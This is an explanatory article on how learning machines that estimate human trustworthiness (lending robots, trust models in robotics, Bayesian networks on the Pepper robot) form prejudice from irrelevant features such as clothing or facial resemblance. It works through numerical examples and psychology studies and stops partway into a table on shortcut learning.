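# How machines that learn whom to trust form prejudices from irrelevant features

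## What it means for a machine to learn whom to trust

Many machines now estimate whether a person will be reliable. A bank's scoring system estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, a fraud filter picks out insurance claims for inspection, and a robot on an assembly line may have to predict whether its human partner will hand over the next part in time. Many of these systems use records of people's past behavior to learn how to distinguish reliable people from unreliable ones, instead of following a rule that someone wrote.

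Those records usually also include details such as people's age, clothes, face, name or address. A system that searches the records for patterns can wrongly treat one of these details as a sign of trustworthiness, then apply that rule to people it has no record of. The result looks much like human prejudice, although it can arise without dislike.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers have not settled what trust is (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*), but much of the research on machines borrows a definition from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness of one party, the trustor, to be vulnerable to the actions of another, the trustee, in the expectation that the trustee will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor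 can monitor or control the trustee.

Under this definition, trust requires something at stake and an expectation that the other party will do what one is relying on them to do, so neither cooperation nor predictability is enough. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Mayer and colleagues point out that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and that employees won't risk bringing bad news because they know what the boss will do.

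A machine fits this definition awkwardly because it has nothing to lose. If a borrower defaults, the loss falls on the bank, not the model. The machine has only the expectation, in the form of a numerical estimate, and a rule for acting on it.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a quality of the trustee, and Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust a gifted technician to do an analysis but not to meet an important customer. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A person can have each quality to a greater or lesser degree, and can have one without the others. A mentor may be honest and well-meaning but know too little about the company to be useful, or may know the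 company thoroughly but not care about the junior employee who confides in her.

The model also includes the trustor's general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person and determines how much the trustor trusts someone they have no information about. The counterpart in a learning machine is its prior, which is its estimate of a person's reliability before it has any evidence about that person.

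### Artificial trust

Artificial trust is a machine's estimate of how far it can rely on another agent for a task. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) treat it as a belief about whether a person can do the task and whether the person will. "Belief" here means only a stored estimate that the machine can act on. They say that this computation differs from trust as humans experience it.

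Research on multi-agent systems, in which many programs pursue goals and delegate tasks to one another, gives a more formal account of trust. *From Manifesta to Krypta*, by Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, defines trust as a relation between a trustor X, a trustee Y, an environment, a task and the goal of X's that the task serves. X's trust depends on three beliefs, about whether Y can do the task, whether Y will do it, and whether outside conditions will help or hinder. Each belief has a degree, and X combines these into a single degree of trust. X relies on Y when that degree exceeds a threshold, which may depend on how much the goal matters. The belief about outside conditions is needed because Y can fail for reasons unrelated to Y's ability or willingness.

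Others cannot directly observe an agent's ability or willingness. Falcone and colleagues therefore distinguish krypta, the unobservable internal features that determine how an agent behaves (such as a surgeon's steadiness of hand), from manifesta, the observable external features (such as a surgeon's gown). In their simulated medical world, a trustor uses a stranger's manifesta to assign the stranger to a category, such as dentist or surgeon, and infers a range of likely skill from that category. They explicitly make the generous assumption that manifesta are never deceptive or misread, so every visible sign is a clue to an internal feature. Outside a simulation, a machine has no such guarantee and isn't told which of the many details it observes are clues.

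Even sensible cues are hard to interpret. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had 54 people play an online game set in a grid-based supermarket, where they collected products for artificial agents. *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023), a shorter paper by the same team, reports that players chose which of two agents to help and could then finish the errand, lie about it or give up. The researchers logged this behaviour as a machine teammate might observe it and derived cues of ability, benevolence and integrity from the log. They then compared these cues with players' overall success in the game and with what players reported about their own trustworthiness. The cues were related to trustworthiness, but the main influence was the player's strategy, or how they weighed the effort of an errand against its benefit. A player might abandon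 an errand out of carelessness or because the walk seemed too long, and it is hard to tell which from a log of moves.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues call the lack of a true measure of human trustworthiness, against which to check a machine's estimate, the main challenge in experiments of this kind. Players' own reports may be wrong. Researchers who define trustworthiness, choose measures for it and then run the study risk confirming their own assumptions. Centeio Jorge and colleagues therefore judge the machine's decisions instead of its estimates, by comparing a trust model with machines that always trust, never trust or choose at random.

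*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, a systematic review by Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), makes it clearer how common such systems are in robotics. The reviewers began with 1,916 papers from 2013 to 2023 and kept the 101 that proposed a mathematical model of trust and tested it in an experiment. In some of these papers the robot is the trustor, and in others it estimates how far a person trusts it, which the reviewers call natural trust. Fifty papers have a machine as trustor, including ten that model trust in both directions. In 40 of those 50, the machine assesses humans, and 17 of the 40 use the person's performance at the task as an input.

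Of the 101 papers reviewed, 54 use only deterministic formulas, most often a weighted sum of factors such as speed or success rate, and only eight rely on machine learning alone. A formula contains only the factors its designer chose, so irrelevant features such as a person's face or clothing affect the result only if the designer includes them. One reviewed model does include such a feature, simulating trust that grows with the familiarity of a person's face. A model that learns from data can pick up these features without anyone choosing them. Vinanzi and colleagues want more use of learning from data, but they warn that training can introduce bias and ask for fairness audits and a wider mix of participants. Evidence from robots in use is limited, since 55 of the 101 papers tested their models only in simulation.

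Researchers have also looked beyond robots. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) applies the same division into ability, benevolence and integrity to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. Here the model is the trustor.

### Learning from examples

The most common way to train a model that judges people starts from a list of past cases. Each case pairs a set of features with an outcome, such as whether the person repaid a loan or handed over a part without dropping it. A feature is any piece of information about the person that the model receives or works out from its input. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Training runs the formula on the past cases, measures how far its predictions fall from the recorded outcomes, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds the numbers settle, and the formula can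 turn a new person's features into a prediction. The procedure only has data on which features and outcomes go together, not on why they do.

In an invented example, a robot lends tools to 100 people at a workshop, 20 with hoods and 80 without. Ten of the hooded borrowers work nights, and so do ten of the others. Night workers return their tools late 80% of the time, because the returns desk is closed when their shift ends. Day workers are late 10% of the time.

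| Borrowers | Number | Returned late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood, night work | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Hood, day work | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| **All with hoods** | **20** | **9** | **45%** |
| No hood, night work | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| No hood, day work | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| **All without hoods** | **80** | **15** | **18.75%** |

Within each shift, borrowers with hoods are late as often as those without. But hooded borrowers as a group are late more than twice as often as the rest, because half of them work nights, compared with only one in eight of the others.

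Now suppose that the robot's camera registers hoods but its records don't include shifts. The model must give every hooded borrower the same predicted chance of a late return, p. If late counts as 1 and on time as 0, and training minimises the squared error, the total error over the 20 hooded cases is 9(1 − p)² + 11p². This is smallest at p = 9/20, or 45%. For borrowers without hoods, the same calculation gives 15/80, or 18.75%. The training has worked as intended, and no other pair of predictions would fit the records better. But a hooded day worker, whose true rate is 10%, gets a prediction of 45%.

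### Three senses of "irrelevant"

The hood seems obviously irrelevant here, but "irrelevant" can mean at least three things, and a feature can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another.

A feature is causally irrelevant if it does not influence whether the person will prove reliable. Taking off his hood does not make a night worker more reliable, because he still finds the desk closed. From here on, "irrelevant feature" has this causal meaning unless otherwise specified. Such a feature can still correlate with reliability in the data, as the hood does.

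A feature is irrelevant in the predictive sense if it doesn't help prediction once conditions change. Suppose the weather turns cold and 40 of the 70 bare-headed day workers put on hoods, but nobody's punctuality changes. Now 13 of the 60 hooded borrowers return late (about 22%), compared with 11 of the 40 without hoods (27.5%). The old pattern has reversed, and a robot that still predicts 45% for a hood would do better to ignore hoods.

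A feature can be causally irrelevant but still predictive, or the reverse. Night work contributes to late returns, but if the workshop installs a drop box that is open at all hours, night workers may become as punctual as anyone else, and night work would then no longer predict lateness. A badge that the workshop issues only to night staff doesn't cause lateness, but it will predict lateness as long as the workshop keeps issuing badges that way and the desk's hours stay the same.

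A feature can be irrelevant in the moral sense even when it predicts well, because a society may bar its use in a decision. If the hood were religious dress, many people would object to a robot that lent fewer tools to those who wore it, however steady the correlation, because each wearer would be judged by the record of others. More data can help to settle whether a feature causes something or will go on predicting it, but not whether using it is fair. Vinanzi and colleagues suggest that trust systems in healthcare and public services should have built-in constraints that reflect legal and cultural norms, including non-discrimination. Such a constraint would apply whether or not the feature improved accuracy.

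In this example, night work contributes to late returns, but it is not evidence against the night workers' ability, benevolence or integrity. They are late because of the desk's opening hours, which Falcone and colleagues would class as an outside condition. A robot that had the shift records would predict late returns correctly, but it or its owner might still misjudge the workers by treating the prediction as a judgment of their character.

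### Generalising and overgeneralising

A machine cannot judge strangers only on their own records, because it has no records for them. Any estimate about a new borrower has to come from other borrowers who share some feature with that person. Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Stereotypical trust and bias in dynamic multi-agent systems*, note that relationships in large, changing systems may also be too short for an agent to gather the experience it needs. Sapienza, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2015), in *The Positive Power of Prejudice*, argue that trust in categories becomes more valuable the larger the population and the less anyone knows about its individual members. Falcone and colleagues observe that people trust this way every day when they rely on waiters and bus drivers they have never met because of their roles.

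Such reliance is reasonable when the shared feature is relevant to the task. A bus driver's uniform, for example, normally goes with a licence and an employer who checks it. A machine overgeneralises when it applies what it learned from some people to others who share only irrelevant features with them. A rule can misjudge an individual without overgeneralising, because every rule about groups misjudges someone. A robot that predicted 10% for all day workers would be wrong about the one who always forgets, but that error would be ordinary uncertainty. The robot that predicts 45% for a hooded day worker overgeneralises by applying the night workers' record to her because of her hood.

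The same rule also underestimates the risk of lending to night workers without hoods, predicting that 18.75% will return their tools late when the true rate is 80%. If the robot refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, it turns away all 20 hooded borrowers, 11 of whom would have returned their tools on time, and lends to the 80 others, 15 of whom return them late. A rule based on shifts would also lend to 80 people, but only eight would return their tools late. If the robot turned away 20 people at random, it could expect about 19 late returns. The hood rule is unfair and worse than the shift rule, but it does better than random refusal on the records the robot has, so an owner who looked only at late returns might be pleased with it.

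In a machine, prejudice is a lasting bias in trust towards or against people because of an irrelevant feature. Sapienza and colleagues use the word more broadly, for trust in categories generally, so they can describe prejudice as having a positive side. Under the narrower definition, useful categories don't count as prejudices. Prejudice in this sense implies no feeling or intention, and it includes undeserved favour as well as undeserved suspicion, so the robot's prejudice helps the bare-headed night workers and harms the hooded day workers. If the robot also keeps a history for each borrower, a run of punctual returns may in time outweigh the hood, but a hooded newcomer has no history and starts at 45%.

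## How trust learned from known people spreads to strangers

The robot in the tool-lending example distrusts a hooded newcomer because of what other people in hoods did. People also judge strangers by their resemblance to people they already know, and psychologists have measured how trust and distrust carry over as that resemblance grows.

### Strangers who look like someone else

FeldmanHall, Dunsmoor and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus generalization as a mechanism for learning to trust*, had volunteers play a trust game repeatedly with three partners, each shown as a picture of a face. In the game, one player decides whether to give money to a partner, the experimenters multiply it, and the partner either shares the proceeds or keeps everything. According to Medical Xpress' *Why do we trust, or not trust, strangers?* (2018), the money grew fourfold, and the three partners shared it 93%,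 60% and 7% of the time.

The volunteers then chose partners for another game from a set of new faces. These looked like strangers, but the researchers had blended each one, to varying degrees, with one of the three original faces. The volunteers did not notice the resemblance, yet they preferred strangers who looked like the reliable partner and avoided those who looked like the cheat. Trust fell steadily as the resemblance to the cheat grew, and even a slight resemblance lowered it. The resemblance was no evidence of anyone's character, since software had produced it.

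Psychologists call this spread stimulus generalisation. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at one bell and then also salivated at bells with a similar tone, though less as the tone moved further from the original. A generalisation gradient is a curve that shows how the response changes with similarity. In the trust game, the gradient returned to a baseline as the resemblance faded, so strangers who looked like none of the original partners were trusted no more or less than that baseline.

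FeldmanHall and colleagues found the same gradients when they scanned volunteers' brains in another experiment. Patterns of activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, tracked how untrustworthy a stranger seemed. During decisions to trust strangers, patterns in the caudate, a region involved in learning from rewards, resembled those from when the volunteers were learning about the original partners. Medical Xpress reports that the more a volunteer's brain activity when judging a stranger matched the activity from learning about the cheat, the more often that volunteer refused to trust. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people reuse what they learned about one person when they meet another.

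FeldmanHall told Popular Science (*Got a good feeling about someone?*) that this makes learning much more efficient and may be closely related to implicit bias.

### Similarity as a weight

A simple formula gives a gradient of this shape. A learner's trust in a stranger is an average of how known people behaved, in which people who resemble the stranger count for more:

T = (w·b + s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …) / (w + s₁ + s₂ + …)

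Here r₁ is the share of occasions on which the first known person proved reliable, and s₁ is that person's similarity to the stranger, from 0 to 1. The baseline b is the learner's trust in someone who resembles nobody it knows, and w is the baseline's weight. Without the baseline, a learner that had met only one person, a cheat, would give every stranger the cheat's score, however little they resembled the cheat.

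The learner also needs a rule that turns differences into similarity. A common choice is s = exp(−d/h), where d is the distance between two people on some measure and h is the width, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose the learner knows only the partner who shared 7% of the time, b is 0.5, w is 0.2, and distance runs from 0 for the same face to 1 for no resemblance. With a width of 0.2, a close lookalike at distance 0.2 gets a trust of 0.22, and a stranger with a faint resemblance, at distance 0.8, gets 0.46, close to the baseline. With a width of 1, the lookalike gets 0.15 and the other stranger 0.20. The wider setting changes trust in the lookalike only a little, but the cheat's behaviour now lowers trust in the person with the faint resemblance almost as much as it does for the lookalike.

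The choice of what to measure matters even more. Suppose the tool-lending robot knows two borrowers well. One wears a hood, works nights and returns 20% of tools on time. The other is bare-headed, works days and returns 90% of them on time. Two strangers arrive, a hooded day worker and a bare-headed night worker. The table gives the robot's trust in each stranger, with the baseline left out (w = 0) and a distance of 1 between people who differ on the measure.

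| What counts as similar | Width h | Hooded day worker (true rate 0.90) | Bare-headed night worker (true rate 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| Clothing | 4 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Shift | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Shift | 4 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

With a narrow width, the robot judges both strangers nearly correctly if it compares shifts, but very wrongly if it compares clothes. A large width reduces the error from comparing clothes, but it also discards most of what the robot learned about shifts. If the robot lends only when trust is at least 0.7, the large width makes it refuse all strangers, including the bare-headed day workers. Adjusting the width therefore can't correct a bad measure, because it can only make the robot's errors smaller for some people while spreading them over more people.

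*Trust beyond reputation* (2011) applies this principle to machines with StereoTrust, a method for estimating the trustworthiness of unknown agents in large networks. The trustor groups the agents it has dealt with into stereotypes, then judges a stranger by its past dealings with every group the stranger fits. It can also use other agents' opinions to judge whether the stranger is more like the good or the bad members of a group, which should reduce some of the unfairness of judging by group alone. But the method does not fix what defines a group. A stereotype can be based on the kind of transaction, which may well be relevant to reliability, or on details in a personal profile, which may not be.

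### How quickly people learn a new cue

FeldmanHall's volunteers already had a lifetime of experience with faces. In *Spontaneous first impressions emerge from brief training*, Lee, Flavell and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can learn to link appearance with character from scratch. They replaced faces with Greebles, computer-generated objects that come in "families" with differently shaped bodies. Forty adults saw pairs of Greebles, one from each of two families, next to a description of a kind or unkind act, such as sharing nuts or throwing eggs. They guessed which Greeble had done it and then learned the answer. Members of one family always did the kind acts and members of the other the unkind ones, but nobody told the participants that there were families.

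After 72 rounds, the participants rated how nice each Greeble was. They rated the kind family higher, and the gap between the families was almost as large for Greebles they had never seen (1.30 times its standard deviation across participants) as for familiar ones (1.45 times). In a second experiment, 36 rounds of training were enough to produce a gap. In a later one, participants saw each Greeble for only a tenth of a second before rating it. They still rated the kind family higher, by 0.93 standard deviations for familiar Greebles and 0.67 for new ones.

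The participants' rule was sensible given the evidence they had, because family predicted behaviour throughout the training. A more troubling result came from a version with 128 adults, in which one visible feature went with kindness and another with competence. The researchers combined the features so that a Greeble's competence did not predict its kindness. The participants learned both links, but they also rated competent Greebles as more trustworthy. This effect was less than half as strong as that of the feature that predicted kindness. Still, it shows that a cue for one quality can affect judgments of another, even when people have enough evidence to separate the two.

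Lee and colleagues used these results in a dispute about where first impressions come from. Some psychologists argue that certain judgments of character from faces are instinctive, partly because people make them so fast. The Greeble experiments weaken that argument, since nobody has an instinct about Greebles and the learned impressions were fast too. Western adults and children also tend to think that people who wear glasses are more intelligent, and glasses are too recent for evolution to have produced that belief. Lee and colleagues suggest that films, comics and storybooks, with their recognisable heroes and villains, give children much the same training. They accept that some impressions may still be instinctive. Their participants all lived in the UK and rated objects on a screen with nothing at stake, so the experiments are better evidence of how easily people form such links than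 of how far they act on them.

### Adults who look like babies

The psychologist Leslie Zebrowitz explains some first impressions differently. She argues that certain facial signals are so useful that people respond even to a trace of them. In *Social Psychological Face Perception*, Zebrowitz and Montepare list four: signs of poor health or genetic disorder, the features of babies, expressions of emotion, and the identity of people one knows. In each case, people overgeneralise their response to faces that merely look similar. The strangers who resembled a known cheat in FeldmanHall's game are an example of the fourth.

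Babies are weak and dependent, so treating one as a capable adult would be dangerous. Underestimating an adult with a round face and large eyes does much less harm to the person making the judgment. A tendency to see baby-faced adults as weak and dependent could therefore persist even though it is unfair to many of them. Earlier research also found that baby-faced adults more often than not have the opposite of the qualities people expect.

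A computer model offers some evidence for this idea. In 2003 Zebrowitz, Fellous and colleagues trained small neural networks to tell babies from adults using 18 measurements of each face, such as its roundness (*Trait Impressions as Overgeneralized Responses to Adaptively Significant Facial Qualities*). On a scale from 0 to 100, the networks' "baby" output averaged 82 for babies and 16 for adults. The researchers then entered the measurements of 80 young adults who were not in the training data. None of them came out as a baby, but their scores ranged from about 6 to 45. Human judges who did not know the scores tended to see the higher-scoring adults as warmer, physically weaker, more submissive and more naive.

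The links were modest, with standardised coefficients between 0.26 and 0.32, so resemblance to babies explains only a small part of such impressions. But the network had learned a legitimate distinction from facial measurements, not social stereotypes, and its partial response to some adults was a by-product of that distinction. The same thing happened with old people, whose small jaws and double chins raised their average baby score to 29, compared with 19 for young adults. The judges did not think the old people looked like babies, so such a resemblance can have an effect without anyone noticing it.

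Emotional expressions may work in a similar way. A person whose mouth turns down slightly at rest can look annoyed when they aren't. The psychologist Bastian Jaeger suggests that people who distrust someone at first sight may be relying on an oversensitive system for detecting emotion rather than any ability to read character. If that is right, people's ratings of how trustworthy a face looks depend partly on the shape of its mouth.

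### A robot that forms a view of newcomers

The robot in *Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) also bases its trust in strangers on past experience, but not on resemblance. The study used SoftBank's humanoid robot Pepper and a game that the psychologist Vanderbilt and colleagues designed for preschool children. In the game, someone hides a sticker in one of two places and advises the player where to look. Helpers always point to the right place and trickers to the wrong one. Of the 90 children in the original experiment, only the five-year-olds could tell helpers from trickers.

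The robot's software extends a model that Patacchiola and Cangelosi published in 2016. The model is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. Its four variables are where the informant believes the sticker is, where the informant points, where the robot believes the sticker is, and where the robot looks. The informant's belief affects where the informant points, and the pointing and the robot's own belief together affect where the robot looks. Keeping the informant's belief separate from the pointing helps the robot distinguish a trick from an honest mistake.

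The robot builds a separate network for each informant. It plays six rounds with the person, follows every suggestion and records whether the sticker was there, then sets the network's probabilities from the recorded frequencies. When a helper later pointed to a place, the network assigned a probability of 0.65 to looking there. When a tricker pointed, the probability was 0.35, so the robot looked in the other place and found the sticker. A version that could not represent deception assigned 0.65 in both cases and was deceived, as the younger children had been.

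A newcomer has no record, so the robot has to make one up from its memories of other people. It begins by giving every stored episode an importance score:

v = |I − H| / (t + 1)

I is −log₂ of the episode's frequency and measures how surprising the episode was, given the rest of that informant's record. H is the record's entropy, or average surprise, and t is the time since the episode. The robot discards episodes that score 0.005 or less and keeps one copy of those up to 0.3, two of those up to 0.6 and three of the rest. Old episodes gradually disappear, and surprising ones last longest.

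Suppose an informant gave good advice five times and bad advice once, and we consider only whether the advice was right. The bad advice has I = log₂ 6, or about 2.58. Each piece of good advice has I = 0.26, and H is 0.65. One time step later, the bad advice scores 0.97 and gets three copies, while each piece of good advice scores 0.19 and keeps one. Bad advice therefore makes up three eighths of what the robot draws on when it meets someone new, although it was only a sixth of the advice given. The rule also works in the other direction, so one honest suggestion from a habitual tricker would count three times.

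The robot samples k/2 episodes from these copies. For each one it adds a mirror image with the sticker in the other place, so that it doesn't acquire a preference for left or right. These k episodes become the newcomer's record, and the robot fits a network to them as it would for anyone else. Vinanzi and colleagues chose k = 10 after comparing the networks produced by different values. They wanted the robot to have a "firm but changeable prejudice" about the newcomer, and a low k would make it gullible while a high one would make it stubborn.

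Vinanzi and colleagues simulated robots that had each met eight informants, in mixes ranging from all helpers to all trickers. From each history, they generated 100 networks for judging newcomers. Robots with mostly good experiences tended to trust newcomers, while robots that had mostly been deceived tended to distrust them. The researchers compare this to the psychologist Erik Erikson's theory that the care infants receive teaches them whether the world is dependable.

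They use "prejudice" to mean more than a bias against people with some irrelevant feature. Pepper uses faces only to recognise individuals. If it doesn't recognise a face, it makes no further use of it and samples from all its memories. A robot with bad past experiences is therefore equally suspicious of every newcomer, including honest ones, whatever group they belong to.

A small change would make the robot judge newcomers by their resemblance to people it has met. Suppose it has met four bare-headed helpers and four hooded trickers, with equally many episodes from each. As designed, it would draw about half its sample from helpers for any newcomer. The change would multiply each episode's chance of selection by a similarity of 1 if the informant and the newcomer match in wearing or not wearing a hood, and 0.25 if they don't. For a hooded newcomer, the four helpers would then have a combined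 weight of 1 and the four trickers a weight of 4, so on average only 20% of the sample would come from helpers. For a bare-headed newcomer, 80% would. The average across one newcomer of each kind would still be 50%, so the similarity weight would shift suspicion onto people in hoods without making the robot more suspicious overall.

With k = 10, the hooded newcomer's record would typically have two good episodes and eight bad ones. Pepper trusts a person only when good episodes outnumber bad ones, so the hooded newcomer would have to give seven correct suggestions before the robot followed her advice. The robot would trust the bare-headed newcomer from the start, even if he were a tricker.

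A designer might still want such a weight. If the four trickers all played for a rival team, a weight for team membership would protect the robot from the next rival without making it distrust everyone else. Facial resemblance would be the easiest measure to add, because face recognition already compares new faces with stored ones, but resemblance has much less to do with honesty than team membership does.

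### How long a first estimate lasts

Setting k amounts to deciding how much evidence it should take to change the robot's mind. The same decision comes up in any system that starts with a prior and updates it, including the tool-lending robot. Its records of hooded borrowers contain 11 punctual returns and 9 late ones. If it treats these as though they were a new hooded borrower's own history, then after n loans, s of them returned on time, its estimate of her reliability is

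(11 + s) / (20 + n)

Before the first loan, the estimate is 11/20, or 0.55. Suppose she is a day worker, whose true rate is 0.9, and she returns her first five tools on time. The estimate rises only to 16/25, or 0.64, because four fifths of the evidence still comes from other people. If the robot refuses anyone below 0.7, she needs ten on-time returns in a row to qualify, which she can make only if the robot lends to her before she qualifies.

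If the same prior has a tenth of the weight, as if it came from 1.1 punctual returns and 0.9 late ones, the starting estimate is still 0.55, but the prejudice fades quickly. One punctual return raises the estimate to 2.1/3, or 0.7, and five raise it to 6.1/7, or 0.87.

A weak prior has drawbacks too, because it discards good information and makes the estimate depend on luck. Suppose the robot records shifts and starts day workers at their true on-time return rate of 0.9. If the prior has a weight of 20 loans, one late return lowers the estimate to 18/21, or 0.86, and the robot keeps lending. With a weight of two loans, the estimate drops to 1.8/3, or 0.6, and the robot refuses. One in ten reliable day workers is late with the first tool, so the robot would turn away a tenth of them after a single late return.

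The next table compares the typical error (the root mean square error) in the robot's estimate for a hooded day worker after five loans.

| Starting estimate | Prior worth 20 loans | Prior worth 2 loans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, from clothing | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 0.90, from shift | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A weak prior halves the error when the starting estimate is wrong and more than triples it when the estimate is right. The robot can't use the number of past loans to determine which case it is in. Twenty loans provide some evidence about the average hooded borrower, but little about how close any one hooded borrower is to that average.

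In this example none of them is close to the average of 55%, because half have a true rate of 20% and half 90%. A prior of this form that matched both the average and the spread would have a weight of about one loan, not 20. A strong prior does suit the day workers, because they all have a rate of 90%. To choose the weights properly, the robot would need repeated loans to the same people, which would show how much borrowers differ within each group. With one loan per person, it cannot distinguish a group split evenly between 20% and 90% from a group in which everyone returns tools 55% of the time.

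The arithmetic also suggests that someone with little experience of a group should change their view of it more after a single encounter with a member. Chang, Abascal and Baldassarri (2026), in *Trust over repeated interactions*, tested this in a trust game with 1,255 White Americans, most of whom played the investor. Their partner was a computer program presented as a White or Latino person, which either shared the money or kept it all. Some participants could then choose a White or a Latino partner for the next round. Among those who had played with a Latino partner, 46.6% chose another Latino partner if the first had shared, compared with 36.1% if the first had kept everything. Among those who had played with a White partner, 62.5% chose another White partner if the first had shared, compared with 57.3% if the first had kept everything.

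Chang and colleagues conclude that participants generalised from Latino partners but not from White ones, but the evidence for this difference is weak. In their regressions, the effect of a partner's bad behaviour was nearly the same for Latino partners (−0.45) and White ones (−0.42), and neither effect was significant at the 5% level. A clearer result came from participants who had invested half their money in the first round, which the researchers take as a sign that they were unsure what to expect. In that group, a bad experience with a Latino partner cut the share who chose another Latino partner from 42.1% to 23.4%. A weak prior would produce this drop, although the researchers had not planned the comparison.

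In experiments with longer series of games, people's priors have sometimes persisted and sometimes changed. According to *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, telling participants about a partner's moral character beforehand can impair their learning of how the partner behaves. In *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, participants rated the faces of White Dutch and Moroccan men for trustworthiness and then played with them repeatedly. Within each group, fair partners shared on 75% of trials and unfair ones on 25%. Playing the game reduced the participants' ethnic bias in trust.

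People may also weigh good and bad evidence unequally, unlike the lending formula. In one study in the meta-analysis, participants learned less from generous partners of another nationality than from generous partners of their own, but learned equally well from ungenerous partners of either. For people who learn this way, an outsider's good behaviour raises a low first estimate less than the formula predicts, while bad behaviour lowers it by the full amount.

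## How training picks up features that do not matter

A similarity rule depends on what counts as similar. In most learning systems, training determines this by adjusting the weight of each feature so that the model's predictions more closely match the recorded outcomes.

### What average error rewards

Most training follows a principle called empirical risk minimisation. Given n past cases, each with features xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, the procedure looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss:

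(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ is the model and ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the outcome. The risk is "empirical" because the average covers the records, not the people the model will be applied to later. A human opinion enters the formula like any other outcome, so if the outcomes are biased ratings, training fits the bias too.

In the tool-lending example, let h be 1 for a borrower with a hood and 0 for one without, and let the model be a + b·h. If b must stay at zero, the robot's best option is to predict the overall rate of 24% for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.182. If b can vary, training arrives at a = 0.1875 and b = 0.2625, which again gives predictions of 18.75% for borrowers without hoods and 45% for those with them, and the error falls to 0.171.

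Using a yes-or-no feature lowers the average squared error by b²q(1 − q), where q is the share of people who have the feature and b is the difference in average outcome between people with it and people without it. For the hood, the reduction is 0.2625² × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.011. The reduction is zero only if both groups have exactly the same average outcome. Training therefore gives some weight to any feature that is correlated with lateness in the records, whatever the reason for the correlation.

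The hood's weight drops to zero if the records include the shift. With s = 1 for night work, the best model of the form a + b·h + c·s has a = 0.1, b = 0 and c = 0.7, and its error is 0.104. Within each shift, hooded borrowers are late as often as the others, so knowing who wears a hood doesn't reduce the error further.

### When the record of the cause is noisy

Suppose the shift records are wrong for a random 20% of people. The table gives the expected figures for the same 100 borrowers.

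| Borrowers | Number | Returned late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood, recorded as day | 10 | 2.4 | 24% |
| No hood, recorded as day | 58 | 7.2 | 12.4% |
| Hood, recorded as night | 10 | 6.6 | 66% |
| No hood, recorded as night | 22 | 7.8 | 35.5% |

Among borrowers recorded as day workers, those with hoods are late about twice as often as those without. The hood still has no influence on lateness, but it now helps identify which records are wrong. Two of the ten hooded "day workers" really work nights, compared with two of the 58 without hoods. Adding the hood to a model that uses only the recorded shift lowers its average error from 0.162 to 0.154, so training keeps the hood.

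More records of the same quality would not change these percentages, but better records would help. If only 5% of records were wrong, the rates for recorded day workers would be 13.5% with a hood and 10.5% without.

Hiding the hood from the model doesn't remove the unfairness either. With correct shift records, the average squared error is 0.125 for hooded borrowers and 0.099 for the rest. With noisy records and no access to the hood, the errors rise to 0.230 and 0.144, so the gap more than triples. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) showed for linear regression that adding the same amount of noise to everyone's features produces unequal errors between groups, even with infinite data for both. On three real datasets, they found that noise widened the gap only where the groups' distributions differed, as the shares of night workers do here.

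*Freeze then Train* (2022), a theoretical analysis, compares the noise in a "core" feature, which remains informative when conditions change, with the noise in a spurious one. Roughly, standard training is sure to learn features that work well under new conditions only when the core feature is less noisy. This condition is hard to meet for machines that judge people, because a camera can detect a hood with few errors, while records of a person's workload, skill or honesty are usually second-hand.

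### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In a standard test, researchers set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the model's accuracy on it afterwards. Any accidental pattern in the training data is then also in the test data, so a model that relies on the pattern passes.

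Researchers trained a small neural network, a model built from layers of simple computing units, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network also did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the researchers changed the positions. It had learned location instead of shape. Either feature was enough to separate the training pictures, so the network could not have determined from them which one the researchers meant.

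Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. The hooded borrower is in the same position as a healthy patient at a hospital with many pneumonia cases.

Researchers have since studied shortcuts mostly on a few standard datasets. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made one of these, called Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. They also trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only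 1,387 of its 162,770 training pictures show blond men, so a network can do well by treating signs of sex as signs of hair colour.

| Task | Irrelevant feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
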